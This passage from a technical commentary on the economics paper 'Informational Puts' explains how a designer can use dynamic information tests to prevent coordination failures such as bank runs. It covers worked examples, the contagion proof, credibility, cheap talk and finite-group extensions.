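Waiting makes the escape harder. If she holds back until participation has fallen to 1/4, which takes about 0.7 of an average gap, the boundary has risen to 1/2 and the escape probability is down to 0.6. Discounted average participation, with the designer discounting at the same rate as the players, shows the full cost:

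| What the designer does at a belief of 0.3, with half the population in | Chance of escape | Discounted average participation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at once | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Tests when participation has fallen to 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Never tests | 0 | 0.25 |

Releasing the information gradually doesn't help either. While the belief is in the lower dominance region, people leave and the boundary rises. Whatever she announces, the chance that the belief ever crosses the boundary is at most 0.3 divided by the level at which it crosses. That level is lowest at the start, so no policy can do better than 0.3 divided by the starting level, even if people always settle on the equilibrium she likes most. The immediate test achieves this bound, except for the small loss from aiming just past the boundary.

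To find the escape probability for any number of states, we start with the total probability of the states in which a person would gain by joining if everyone joined from now on. We then add probability from the losing states, smallest loss first, until the average gain is zero. In the example, with half the population in, joining gains 7/6 a year in the good state and loses 5/6 a year in the bad state. The good state has probability 0.3 and contributes 0.3 × 7/6 = 0.35 to the average. Adding 0.42 of probability from the bad state offsets this, since 0.42 × 5/6 = 0.35, so the escape probability is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72.

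The paper's general definition of the escape probability appears to contain a slip. It gives the *largest* p such that every belief reachable with probability p still lies in the lower dominance region. That is always 1, because the only belief that the designer can reach with certainty is the current one, which is in the region. The word should be *smallest*. In the example, a belief reachable with probability p can be at most 0.3/p, which is at or below 5/12 once p is at least 0.72, so the escape probability is 0.72. The version that Koh and colleagues posted in November 2024 has the same wording as the December one. The proof uses the number as an upper limit on the chance of escape, which is the corrected meaning, so the slip does not affect the theorem.

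Under the third rule, if nobody has joined at the start, the boundary is 7/12 and the escape probability is 0.514. That is more than the 0.4 the designer could guarantee with one public announcement, but less than the 0.6 she could guarantee with private messages. The multiplicity gap closes partly because the best case is worse than in the one-shot game. In the one-shot game, people who start with a belief of 0.3 and trust each other to join can all join at once. Over time, the first person to join has to wait while the venture is nearly empty, and at a belief of 0.3 joining isn't worthwhile, however much they trust the others to follow.

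How long she is stuck depends on λ and r. If clocks tick very rarely compared with how fast people discount, the boundary for an empty venture approaches 3/4 and the escape probability falls to 0.4. If they tick very often, the boundary approaches 1/2 and the escape probability rises to 0.6. These limits match the two one-shot guarantees. In the first case, someone who joins an empty venture expects to be stuck alone, so she is in the position of a person who counts on nobody. In the second, she hardly discounts the future, so while she is stuck she faces every participation share from 0 to 1 with equal weight, as the marginal person does in a global game.

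### Why it is called a put

The name comes from finance, where a put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price and so protects her if the market falls. The Federal Reserve has stepped in during US market downturns so often that investors have arguably come to feel insured against them, as if they held a put. Koh and colleagues compare their policy to this "Fed put", and cite a 2002 article by Miller, Weller and Zhang on its earlier form, the "Greenspan put". In the venture, people who join know that if others start to leave, the designer will respond with a test that will very probably bring them back.

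The protection is narrower than the analogy suggests. It covers the risk that others lose faith, but not the risk that the venture is bad. It can also fail, since about one test in 200 gives a bad result at a belief of 0.3. A central bank can change what investors earn, for example by cutting interest rates, whereas the designer can only inform people.

Each person joins because a test would very probably keep the others in, and joining is worthwhile if they stay. The tests are not a threat. Someone who makes a decision alone is never worse off for having more information, so information by itself is a poor punishment. Each person is also too small to affect participation and knows that the designer will never notice whether she has left, so preventing a test is not her reason for joining.

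## Why only one equilibrium survives

Koh and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium under the three rules, everyone whose clock ticks joins whenever the belief is above the lower boundary. This rules out the equilibrium in which people leave at every tick. The proof is a contagion argument that starts with the beliefs at which joining is best whatever others do. Each round extends this range slightly downwards, until it covers every belief above the lower boundary.

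Each round deletes the plans that no player would follow, given the plans earlier rounds have left open to the others. Guimaraes, Machado and Pereira (2020) point out in *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions* that every Nash equilibrium survives this deletion, although some surviving plans may not be equilibria. So if "join" is the only plan left at some belief, people join there in every equilibrium. Everyone joining is also an equilibrium, because above the lower boundary joining is the best reply when everyone else joins. Koh and colleagues use subgame perfection because the deletion has to cover situations that arise only after many people have left.

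### Where the contagion starts

In the worked example, the lower and upper boundaries are parallel and 1/6 apart. D is the distance from the belief down to the lower boundary. If D is more than 1/6, the belief is above the upper boundary, so a person joins regardless of what others do.

In other games the gap between the boundaries may vary with participation. Koh and colleagues then start from the widest gap, which leaves out some points where joining is dominant but gives the first line the same shape as the lower boundary. Every later line keeps that shape, so a drop in participation raises every line by the same known amount, which in the example is a third of the drop. Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, similarly shifted a whole curve sideways to complete their proof of uniqueness.

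### What a person just below the line can expect

Suppose earlier rounds have shown that everyone joins whenever D is at least c. A person whose clock ticks when D is slightly less than c doesn't know what others will do when D is below c, so the proof has to allow for anything they might do there.

Until the designer runs a test, participation stays within the tolerance of the target, which is the best possible path. This holds whether the others are joining, leaving or doing some of each, because if more of them had left, the designer would already have run a test.

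The silence can end without a test if participation rises far enough to bring D up to c. From then on everyone joins, participation keeps rising, the lower boundary keeps falling, and D stays above c. Otherwise the shortfall reaches the tolerance and the designer runs a test. If the result is good and lifts D to at least c, everyone joins from then on, and the shortfall shrinks as people come back. If the result is bad, the proof assumes that everyone leaves at their next tick and never returns.

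The person's expected gain from joining follows from these cases. If everyone joined from now on, she would gain 2D a year on average, since the gain is zero at the boundary and rises by 2 for each unit of belief. The shortfall costs her at most the tolerance. After a bad result, she faces participation that falls instead of rising. Under her weights, average participation is 1 − 2(1 − A)/3 if everyone joins and 2A/3 if everyone leaves, and the difference is 1/3 whatever A is. So

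gain per year ≥ 2D − tolerance − (chance of a bad result)/3.

At a belief of 0.3 with everyone in, D is 0.05, the tolerance is 0.00018 and the probability of a bad result is about 0.0048. The gain is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.0002 − 0.0016, or about 0.098 a year. Without the designer, a person with the same belief would lose 0.233 a year if everyone else left.

### Why the line moves

The bound holds only if a good result brings D up to c. By the time a test happens, the line has risen by at most T/3, where T is the tolerance. A good result raises her belief by 2T/3, so her belief reaches the line even if it started T/3 below.

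Everyone who chooses within about T/3 below the old line therefore joins, and this gives a new line, lower than the old one and parallel to it. If c′ is the new distance, it satisfies

c′ + T(c′)/3 = c,

where T(c′) is the tolerance at that distance. The next round starts from c′.

The published constants need a small correction. Koh and colleagues set the upward step to exactly twice the slope of the boundary times the tolerance. But the tolerance shrinks slightly as participation falls, so a person at the edge of the new line would end up just short of the old one after a good result. In the example, the argument works if the line moves one percent less in each round, or if the upward step is slightly larger.

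The line can settle only at the lower boundary. If it settled anywhere above, the tolerance there would be positive, and the next round would lower the line by about a third of that tolerance, so it would not have settled. Each round lowers the line by less as it falls, but the rounds bring it arbitrarily close to the boundary. Any given belief above the boundary is therefore covered after a finite number of rounds.

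### What each design choice does

The gain of 2D must offset all the risks, and it approaches zero near the lower boundary. The risks must therefore shrink at least as fast, which explains the sizes in the policy.

The tolerance is proportional to D² when D is small. If the designer instead always waited for a shortfall of a tenth of D, the upward step would be D/15 and the downward step D/2, so a bad result would have a probability of about 12 percent at every distance from the boundary. That risk would lower a person's expected payoff by about 0.039 a year. Her gain of 2D would be smaller than this once D fell below about 0.02, and the argument would go no further. With a tolerance proportional to D², the chance of a bad result is proportional to D, so the loss from that risk shrinks along with the gain as D falls.

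If the designer let participation fall a long way before acting, the lower boundary would also rise towards the belief, or past it, and a person who joined would spend much of her time in a half-empty venture.

The upward step has to be large relative to the slope of the boundary. A step of T/3 would just make up for the people who had left, so the line would not move. A step larger than 2T/3 would move the line further each time, but by the averaging rule it would also make a bad result more likely.

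The downward step has to be large relative to the upward one so that bad results are rare. If the two steps were equal, good and bad results would each have a probability of 1/2. The loss from the risk would then be 1/6 a year, and the argument would stop at a D of 1/12, halfway across the open strip. Bad results would be even rarer if each one made it certain that the venture is bad, but the designer would not want to run such a test.

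In the model of Frankel and Pauzner, where news goes either way at random, contagion spreads both from the side where joining is dominant and from the side where staying out is dominant, and the two meet on a single dividing line. In the designer's policy, contagion doesn't spread up from the lower boundary, because a bad result never takes the belief across it.

### Six hundred rounds, or eighteen

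With the constants from the earlier calculation, including a safety factor of 1/2, the first round lowers the line by less than 0.0006. Later rounds move it by less and less.

| Distance of the line above the lower boundary | Belief at which people join, with everyone in | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | about 180 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | about 610 |
| 0.025 | 0.275 | about 1,420 |
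| 0.01 | 0.26 | about 3,780 |

Raising the safety factor towards 1 halves these numbers. They count steps of reasoning, not tests or months.

The numbers are large because the general proof is generous with its bounds. Koh and colleagues have to cover every game with two actions and strategic complements, and they measure a person's total gain until her next tick. They show that it is at least

G − [L × tolerance × (1 + p) + L × (1 − p)]/λ,

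where G is her gain if everyone joins from now on, p is the probability that the test brings the belief back over the line, and L is the rate at which the gain from joining rises with participation. After a bad result, this formula treats participation as if it dropped to nothing at once, though in fact it drains away as clocks tick. It also ignores the way discounting shortens the time that matters to her. Then they replace G with a lower bound that in the example is less than half its true value, and cut the distance to the boundary in half for good measure. When the line is at 0.05, the result guarantees her a gain of only about 0.01 a year, compared with 0.098 from the direct calculation.

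The direct calculation allows a much larger tolerance. If the tolerance is 3D² and the other rules are unchanged, the inequality for the gain per year holds at every round from 1/6 down to zero, and the line falls below 0.05 after 18 rounds. The designer would run a test at a belief of 0.3 when about 0.7 percent of people were missing, instead of 0.018 percent. The test would be riskier, with a 16 percent chance of a bad result instead of half a percent, but a person at 0.3 would still gain at least 0.035 a year by joining. The hundreds of rounds therefore come from the published bound, not from the venture itself, though people may not be able to reason through even 18.

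### Is the argument circular?

People join at a belief of 0.3 because they expect others to join after a test. The theorem also implies that others will join after *any* result, even a bad one. These two claims can look as if they rely on each other, and the proof would be circular if it used the second to show the first.

The argument at a belief of 0.3 does not use the argument at 0.275, where a bad result would leave the belief. A person at 0.3 counts on others after a good result only because earlier rounds of the proof have already settled what they do there. For the bad result, she assumes the worst, which is that everyone leaves for good. The table shows that the proof reaches 0.3 after about 610 rounds and 0.275 only after about 1,420.

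When all the rounds are complete, people join at 0.275 too, so a bad result doesn't end the venture as she feared. This strengthens her reason for joining, because she was already willing to join even if a bad result ended the venture.

A footnote in the paper describes the worst case after a bad signal as everyone playing action 1, which is joining. That would make the argument circular. The action should be 0, and the appendix correctly has everyone switching to action 0 after the bad signal.

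The contagion needs a starting point. In the first round, a good result may raise the belief to a level at which people join even if they expect everyone else to leave. Without a dominant state, no such level would exist.

### More than two states

With several states, the lower and upper boundaries become surfaces. Koh and colleagues avoid these surfaces by reducing the problem to two states. Every test moves the belief along the line towards certainty about the dominant state, so the belief stays on that line while it is outside the lower dominance region, whatever people do.

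Each line can then stand for a game with two states. One is the dominant state, and the other is an artificial state that mixes all the rest in fixed proportions. The gain from joining in the artificial state is the average of the gains in the states it mixes, weighted by those proportions. This works because a person cares only about her expected gain, which is an average over the states.

In the earlier example, a venture is good with probability 0.30, middling with 0.40 and bad with 0.30. Let the gain from joining a middling venture be A − 1/2. The middling and bad states keep their odds of four to three, so the artificial state that combines them has a gain of (4/7)(A − 1/2) + (3/7)(A − 3/2), or about A − 0.93. The good state still has a gain of A + 1/2. When half the population has joined, the boundaries on this line are at probabilities of 0.183 and 0.417 for the good state. The current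 probability of 0.30 lies between them, so D is about 0.117, and the proof for two states applies.

If everyone is in, this line has no lower boundary. Even the artificial state gives a gain of 0.07 when everyone stays, so joining could make sense at every point. D is then the distance to the end of the line, where the good state has probability zero. Beliefs must never reach that end, because once people are certain that the state is not the good one, no later test can change their minds and the contagion cannot start. A bad result moves beliefs only half the remaining distance, so they never reach the end.

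The distance between the boundaries on this line now varies with participation. The strip is 0.183 wide when everyone participates and 0.233 wide when half do. The proof starts from the 0.233 width.

The last step is to check that the same constants work for all of the infinitely many lines. The important constant is the lower bound on the value of joining in the dominant state if everyone joins from now on. Every line ends at that state, so the same bound applies to all of them.

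### Why the guarantee equals the best case

Above the lower boundary, the result follows almost immediately because everyone joins at their first opportunity in every equilibrium. Participation then rises as fast as the clocks allow, and no policy could make it rise faster, even if people always settled on the designer's preferred equilibrium. Her worst-case and best-case values are therefore equal for any objective that rises with participation, however patient she is.

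At or below the boundary, she can't get that path for certain. Koh and colleagues find an upper limit on what she could achieve with any policy, even in the most favourable equilibrium, and then show that her policy approaches that limit.

The ceiling exists because the chance of escape is at most the current belief divided by the boundary's starting level. With more than two states, the beliefs at which escape happens may differ in several ways at once. The limit still applies, because if joining is worthwhile at each of several beliefs when everyone joins, it is also worthwhile at their average.

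When the belief never escapes, participation simply declines. When it does escape, participation can do no better than if everyone had been joining from the very start. Write p* for the highest possible probability of escape. The best-case value is then at most

p* × (value of the fastest climb) + (1 − p*) × (value of the steady decline).

The designer can get as close as she likes to this ceiling with her immediate test. With a probability just under p*, the test moves the belief slightly above the boundary, and the contagion argument then guarantees that participation climbs as fast as possible in every equilibrium. Otherwise, participation declines, which is no worse than the formula allows. The guarantee is therefore at least the ceiling minus an arbitrarily small amount. Since the best case can't be below the guarantee or above the ceiling, all three are equal.

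Suppose the belief is 0.3, and the designer values average participation, discounted at the same rate the players use. This table shows the common value for three starting points.

| Share inside at the start | Chance of escape | Average if everyone joins | Average if everyone leaves | Best case and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not needed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
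| 0 | 0.514 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.257 |

When everyone is in, she gets the full value of 1. In the other two rows she has to aim slightly past the boundary, so she can approach the value but not reach it. With half the population in, a test that passes with probability 0.71 instead of 0.72 guarantees 0.605, and each further reduction of 0.01 in that probability lowers the guarantee by another 0.005. If a pass left the belief exactly on the boundary and she then stayed silent, people would be indifferent even if they were sure that everyone else would join. In the worst equilibrium they would all leave, and she would gain nothing from the test.

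## Whether the designer will keep the promise

The proof that everyone joins assumes that the designer runs a test whenever participation falls short by the tolerance. In a large population, her promise to do so prevents such a shortfall in equilibrium, so she never has to run the test. If people thought she wouldn't run it, everyone leaving would again be an equilibrium at a belief of 0.3. Koh and colleagues therefore require the policy to be sequentially optimal, meaning that after any history, including one in which many people have left, the designer cannot guarantee herself more by switching to a different policy.

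### Two tests that both keep people in

Suppose everyone was taking part at a belief of 0.3 and 182 people in a million are now absent, so a test is due. A good result will raise the belief to 0.30012. The designer must also decide how far a bad result will lower it, and by the averaging rule, the larger the drop, the less likely the bad result. The least likely bad result is conclusive, which means it proves the venture is bad. The policy described earlier uses an inconclusive bad result, which lowers the belief only halfway to the lower boundary of 0.25.

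| | Conclusive bad news | Inconclusive bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after a bad result | 0 | 0.275 |
| Chance of a good result | 99.96% | 99.52% |
| What people do after a bad result | everyone leaves | everyone joins |
| Average participation the designer can count on | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |

Conclusive news looks better to the players because the risk of a bad result is about twelve times smaller. Koh and colleagues note that a policy based on it also leaves only one equilibrium. The two policies are initially worth the same to the designer because she expects to run neither test.

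They differ once people have left. When the belief is 0, no later test can help, so everyone leaves at the next tick, and the designer's discounted average participation falls from about 1 to about 0.5. The chance of this is 4 in 10,000, so it lowers her expected average by about 0.0002.

That tiny loss is enough to make her promise not credible. If she skips the conclusive test once and people still expect her to run the next one, everyone joins and she avoids the risk of the test failing. The same reasoning applies the next time, so she always prefers to put the test off. People can work this out, so the promised test doesn't reassure them. The temptation is larger under the looser tolerance of 3D², where the direct calculation still gave a unique equilibrium. The conclusive test would then fail 1.6 percent of the time, and she would lose 0.008 by running it.

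When news is inconclusive, the belief stays above the boundary after either a good or a bad result, and everyone joins at the first opportunity. No policy can give the designer more than that, so she can't gain by switching. If she is not yet due to run a test, everyone joins at the first opportunity even if she stays silent. These two cases complete the proof of sequential optimality above the boundary.

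In theory, the guarantee also holds after three bad results in a row. The belief would fall from 0.3 to 0.275, then 0.2625, then about 0.256, and everyone joining would still be the only equilibrium. By then, the designer would have to react when 3 people in a million were missing. But the probability of three bad results in a row is only about one in 65 million, even if people kept leaving and forced her to run all three tests.

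### Willing, but only just

The policy is sequentially optimal, so the designer never gains by breaking her promise to run the test, but she does not strictly prefer to keep it on any particular occasion. She gets the same participation whether she runs the test now or skips it once, provided people expect her to run the next one. She would lose by abandoning the policy altogether, because permanent silence would guarantee her only 0.5 instead of 1.

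A small loss from breaking her promise would give her that reason. *Time-consistent implementation* (2024) studies governments that announce how they will react to what the public does and incur some loss if they later react differently. In many games where people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small ability to commit is enough for the government to obtain its best time-consistent outcome. The theorem does not carry over directly to the venture, which has only two actions. But the designer gains nothing by breaking her promise, so any embarrassment at all would be enough to make her keep it.

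Below the lower boundary, the designer can always gain by deviating from her plan, so the theorem claims less. With half the population in at a belief of 0.3, she can approach a pass probability of 0.72 but not reach it, so another policy could always get slightly closer than the one she has planned. No policy is best, so none can be sequentially optimal in the strict sense. Koh and colleagues prove instead that she can make the gain from deviating as small as she likes. With a planned pass probability of 0.719, for example, the gain is 0.0005.

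This temptation arises only if the venture starts below the boundary, because her policy never lets it fall there from above. A fail that proves the venture bad also does her no harm below the boundary, because everyone is already leaving and would keep leaving if she stayed silent.

### Announcements without a test

So far the designer has run tests and had to publish the results as they come out. Koh and colleagues claim that above the boundary she doesn't need this commitment. She could simply know whether the venture is good and make a statement. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and that nobody can check.

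To reproduce the test at a belief of 0.3, the designer would issue a warning 0.499 percent of the time if the venture is bad and 0.442 percent of the time if it is good, and otherwise reassure people. Nobody could tell if she used other odds. But a warning and a reassurance lead to the same participation, so she has no reason to prefer either and loses nothing by using these odds. People who expect them then draw the right conclusions from what she says, and everyone joins.

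Conclusive news could not work this way. If the designer announced proof that the venture was bad, everyone would leave, so she would never announce it, and people would learn nothing from her reassurances. The same problem arises below the boundary. With half the population in, average participation is 0.75 after a pass and 0.25 after a fail. Without a binding commitment, she would always announce a pass, so people would learn nothing and leave. There she still has to commit to publishing whatever the test shows.

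Even above the boundary, cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which people ignore it. If nobody listens, the designer has no reason to make her statements informative, and if they are uninformative, people have no reason to listen. When people ignore the announcements, everyone leaving is again an equilibrium at 0.3. Koh and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to policymakers who fear that people will miscoordinate but not that they will misunderstand the announcements.

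In the cheap-talk version, the designer prepares for the worst equilibrium among the players but counts on the best one between the players and herself, which is an uncomfortable combination. With a real test whose odds are known, the players do not need to trust her in this way, since anyone who knows the odds and sees the result would be making a mistake not to revise their belief. The cheap-talk version is better read as showing how little the designer is tempted to lie than as a policy to rely on.

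### Threats, loans and insurance

Economists who design rules for groups have long relied on promises about what would happen if someone misbehaved. Suppose an official wants two heirs to report honestly which of them a painting was left to, and threatens to burn it if their reports disagree. The threat may produce honest reports, but if the reports do disagree, the official would rather give the painting to somebody than burn it. In *Credible Implementation*, Corchón, Chakravorti and Wilkie (1993) argue that carrying out such rewards and punishments is generally not in the designer's interest, so rules that depend on them are hard to believe.

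Clever rules can achieve much less when the designer's promises must be credible. Corchón and colleagues find, for instance, that no fair rule of social choice can be credibly implemented. They also reach the odd conclusion that a designer can be worse off for knowing too much about the economy, probably because a designer who knows exactly what she would prefer after a deviation can't credibly threaten anything else.

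The objection does not apply to the informational put because the test, unlike a punishment, hurts neither the people who stay nor the designer. Knowing whether the venture is good or bad doesn't weaken her promise either, since she wants people to take part in both cases.

Support for banks is closer to the put, because it too reassures people instead of threatening them. In the Marketplace interview *A Nobel Prize-winning economist's view of bank runs and deposit insurance* (2022), Dybvig said that persuading people to move to a better equilibrium is less powerful than a policy such as deposit insurance, which removes the bad one. The put is meant to remove the bad equilibrium by persuasion alone.

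In his Nobel lecture, Dybvig ranks the policies partly by how far depositors can rely on them. During a run, a central bank may decide that a bank's shortage is due to fraud and refuse to lend, and depositors who foresee this may run anyway. Koh and colleagues cite the lecture to say that deposit insurance may not be credible. Dybvig acknowledges this in a footnote, but his main doubt is about central bank lending. An insurer has less reason to judge a bank unworthy because its payments go to depositors and not necessarily to the bank's owners. A more likely problem is that the insurance fund or the government behind it can't pay.

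In the worked example, if only 45 percent joined in the one-shot game at a belief of 0.3, each would lose 0.45, and a guarantor who had promised to cover joiners' losses would need to be able to pay about 0.2 per head of the whole population. A test, by contrast, costs the same to run whether a hundred people have left or half the population has. Koh and colleagues conclude that information can be credible without any financial backing, and within their model this is an advantage over insurance.

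The designer also has to make promises in advance and without gaps. Dybvig recalls the failure of Continental Illinois, a bank with many deposits above the insured limit. The holders of those deposits ran, and the regulators then covered most of them anyway, so the regulators bore the cost of full insurance and got only part of the benefit. A designer who would run tests in an emergency but has not said so has the same problem, because people deciding whether to leave cannot count on a test they have not heard about.

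### Binding herself by telling more

A designer who faces one listener has a different way to keep her word. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) study a platform that wants to hold a person's attention for as long as possible. In their example, the person must choose between two actions and loses 1 if she picks the wrong one. One action is right with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, so if she chooses at once, her expected loss is 1/3. She also loses 1/9 for each period she waits, so she will wait at most three periods to learn for certain which action is right.

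The platform can promise a user that it will say nothing for three periods and then disclose everything. But when the third period arrives, she has already waited and knows no more than she did at the start, so the platform would rather make the same promise again and keep her longer. She can foresee this.

The remedy is to release information gradually. After one period her belief moves to 2/9 or 7/9, after two to 1/9 or 8/9, and after three she learns the truth. Her chance of choosing wrongly falls from 1/3 to 2/9 and then to 1/9, so at every point the remaining information is worth exactly the remaining wait. The platform keeps its promise because it can't take back what it has already told her, and she would stop and choose if it tried to prolong the wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an optimal plan for a single listener can always be rearranged in this way.

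The designer of the put gives nothing away in advance, and she keeps her promise because she does equally well after either result. She also needs a stronger kind of credibility than the designer in *Attention Capture*, whose plan must be optimal only at points the listener can reach while following it, because a listener who deviates by stopping ends the game. In the venture, the test comes only after people have deviated, so the promise must hold at points that nobody expects to reach.

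### What people still have to trust

Even a designer who is not tempted to break the promise must be able to run a test whose odds people know. The test is informative only because its two warning rates differ, at 0.442 and 0.499 percent. If people thought the rates were equal, a good result would not raise their belief and the contagion argument would fail. People can't learn the rates from experience, because if the policy works, there is no record to look at. Even with a record, an observer would need the results of about 114,000 such tests on good ventures and as many on bad ones to tell the rates apart with reasonable confidence. Under the looser tolerance, the rates are 15.3 and 17.3 percent, and the observer would still need about 2,800 of each.

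The odds therefore have to be visible in the test's design. One possibility is a sealed lottery that triggers a warning with probability 0.442 percent, whatever the state of the venture, and an inspection with a further probability of 0.057 percent, or about 1 in 1,700. The inspector issues a warning if the venture is bad. People see whether there is a warning, but not whether it came from the lottery or an inspection. Anyone can check the lottery's odds beforehand, so people need to trust only that the inspection is honest and that the draw stays secret.

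People must also know what the designer wants. *Credible Reforms* (2020) points out that when a government changes its own incentives so that it will keep its promises, this helps only if the public knows exactly what the new incentives are. If people think the government probably still has its old ones, the problem remains. The venture's designer is willing to keep her promise because she cares only about participation, but a public authority may well care about the players too.

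Suppose staying out pays zero, everyone is in, and the belief that the venture is good is 0.3. Silence gives each person 0.1 a year. Full disclosure gives 1.5 a year if the venture is good and an average loss of about 0.42 while people leave if it is bad, or 0.16 on average. A regulator who put the players first would therefore publish everything she could find out before anyone had left, and everyone would leave seven times in ten.

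## Changing the assumptions: frictions, finite groups, outside news and irreversible choices

The analysis so far assumes that people reconsider at different times, that there are infinitely many of them, that the designer is their only source of news, and that anyone who joins can later leave. Koh and colleagues relax several of these assumptions in the appendices of *Informational Puts*, and other economists have studied games in which some of them fail completely.

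### If everyone could move at once

Suppose the belief is 0.3, everyone has joined, and anyone can join or leave at any instant. If they all leave at the same moment, participation drops from 1 to 0 before the designer can react. A small test might then raise the belief to 0.30012, but "nobody joins" is still an equilibrium at that belief, so nobody comes back. A person loses nothing by leaving, since she can return the instant the others do. People are in effect playing the one-shot game again at every instant, so the designer can guarantee only the average participation that one public test guarantees, which is just under 0.4.

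The guarantee is 1 if people have to wait for a clock to tick, however short the wait. Some friction is therefore necessary, but Koh and colleagues point out that its form hardly matters. The clocks can tick quickly or slowly, and their rate can change over time or with participation.

The designer has to respond before too many people leave. Suppose clocks tick once a day on average and people hardly discount the future over such short periods. At a belief of 0.3 with everyone participating, the published formula sets the tolerance at about 570 people in a million. If everyone whose clock ticks leaves, participation falls that far in 49 seconds. If the designer does nothing for a little over five hours, a fifth of the population has left and joining is a mistake even if everyone else joins. If she needs a full day to prepare a test, 63 percent have left, the lower boundary has risen to 0.41,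 and the best remaining test has a 74 percent chance of bringing people back. A bank whose customers can all withdraw in one afternoon is therefore much harder to protect this way than one financed by loans that fall due on different dates.

The model also gives everyone the same payoffs. Koh and colleagues expect that differences between people would make the designer's task easier, as the enthusiasts did in the one-shot game, but they don't prove it.

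### A finite group

In a finite group, the share of clocks that tick in a given week varies by chance, so participation can fall short of the target even if everybody joins at the first opportunity. The designer sees only total participation and can't tell whether a shortfall comes from chance or a loss of confidence, so she runs the test either way. The rule as written also triggers a test when participation exceeds the target by the tolerance, and participation can't exceed the target in an infinite population.

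If everyone is already in and stays in, nothing varies and the designer remains silent. While a group is growing, however, chance variation can trigger tests. Suppose half of a group of 10,000 are in and the belief is 0.45, a little above the lower boundary of 0.417. After a twentieth of an average gap between ticks, about 244 more people should have joined, but the actual number will typically be about 15 higher or lower. The published tolerance at that point is just over one person, so the designer would run test after test as the group grew, although nobody was leaving. Under the looser tolerance of 3D², where D is the distance to the lower boundary, she would wait for a discrepancy of 52 people, which would seldom occur by chance.

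Koh and colleagues prove that the policy still works in a large enough finite group. There is a constant G such that, in a group of N people, everyone joins in every equilibrium whenever the belief exceeds the lower boundary by more than (GN)^(−1/9). If the starting belief is above the boundary, the difference between the best case and the guarantee is at most a constant times N^(−1/9). The policy is sequentially optimal only in the limit as N grows.

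The exponent is so small because of how the proof bounds random variation in participation. It shows that the probability of participation straying by more than a tolerance T is at most a multiple of 1/(NT⁴). Near the boundary, T is proportional to D², so this bound is a multiple of 1/(ND⁸). The risk has to be smaller than the gain from joining, which is proportional to D, so D⁹ has to be larger than a multiple of 1/N.

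| Number of people | N^(−1/9) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 1 million | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 |
| 8 billion | 0.08 |

Halving the bound takes 512 times as many people, and the constant raises the number needed further. Even with the most favourable values the proof allows, G is about 5 × 10⁻¹² in the worked example. At a belief of 0.3 with everyone in, D is 0.05, so the theorem applies only if the group has about 10²³ members, more than ten trillion times the number of people alive.

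Most of this comes from the method of proof. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the probability of a deviation larger than T by 2e^(−2NT²), which falls much faster as the group grows. Using it in the same argument makes the margin above the boundary shrink at a rate close to N^(−1/4), and the group then needs about 400 million members instead of 10²³. With the looser tolerance as well, some tens of thousands are enough. The published theorem shows that the result holds in the limit, but it is a poor guide to how large a group must be.

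### A pessimistic finite group

If the starting belief is in the lower dominance region, the designer's guarantee in a finite group of N players is again within a constant times N^(−1/9) of her guarantee in an infinite group. But her best case may be better in a finite group, which could open a gap between it and her guarantee.

A single person can influence a small group. In the two-player version of the venture at a belief of 0.3, a lone member loses 0.9 a year, and each player gains 0.1 a year if both are in. If one player joins an empty venture and the other follows when their clock next ticks, the first player's expected payoff is positive as long as the clocks tick more than nine times as fast as the players discount the future. It is then an equilibrium for one player to lead and the other to follow. In an infinite population, no one would notice a lone joiner, so nobody would lead.

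Koh and colleagues close the gap only under extra conditions. The payoff from joining must not fall as others join, the payoff from staying out must not rise, and people must be very impatient compared with the rate at which they can revise. The proof lowers the boundary by an allowance for each person's influence on others. In the worked example, if staying out always pays zero, the allowance is (4/√N + 3λ/r)/(1/2), where λ is the rate at which clocks tick and r is the discount rate. When λ equals r, the allowance is more than 6, which is useless because beliefs only run from 0 to 1. Even in an enormous group, r has to be 120 times λ to bring the allowance down to 0.05. If clocks ticked once in ten years, people would have to value a payment a month away at only 37 percent of its amount. The size of the gap for patient people in a finite group remains an open question.

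### Private signals over time

Private messages raised the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.6 in the one-shot game, but they can't help here above the lower boundary. The put already gets everyone to join at the first opportunity in every equilibrium, and messages can't make that opportunity arrive sooner.

Below the boundary, Koh and colleagues have only a ceiling. To find it, they let the designer steer each person's belief separately, subject to the averaging rule, and ignore whether all those beliefs could arise together. They then let a person join whenever she would be willing to if everyone else were already in, which in the example means a belief above 1/4. A person's belief ever gets there with probability at most p*(μ, 1), the escape probability computed as if participation were full. A public test escapes with probability p*(μ, A), where A is actual participation. The advantage of private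 messages is therefore at most

[p*(μ, 1) − p*(μ, A)] × (value of the fastest climb − value of the steady decline).

The theorem in the paper has the two probabilities in the opposite order, but the proof gives the order shown here. The printed order would make the advantage negative, which is impossible because a designer who can send private messages can always send everyone the same message.

| Belief | Share inside at the start | Guarantee with public tests | Ceiling with private messages |
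|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The values in the table are discounted average participation. In the last row the two probabilities coincide, so private messages add nothing. In the first two rows the ceiling is what the designer would get if everyone always joined, so it is uninformative. The true value lies between the columns. Finding it would require a description of which combinations of private beliefs can arise over time, and nobody has one yet.

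The ceiling also applies only if the designer's objective is convex, meaning that she likes a gamble between two paths of participation at least as much as their average. Average participation is a convex objective, but the objective of a designer who cares most about avoiding very low participation is not. Private messages might be more useful to her because they can persuade part of the population for certain instead of everyone some of the time.

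### News the designer does not control

People waiting to see whether a currency peg or a bank survives learn something each day it does. Koh and colleagues study such a case, in which a regime can fail at any moment and is more likely to fail soon when it is weaker or when more people attack it. An attacker pays a running cost and receives a lump sum if the regime falls during the attack. Here, joining means refraining from attack, and in the dominant state the regime is so strong that attacking loses money even if everyone attacks.

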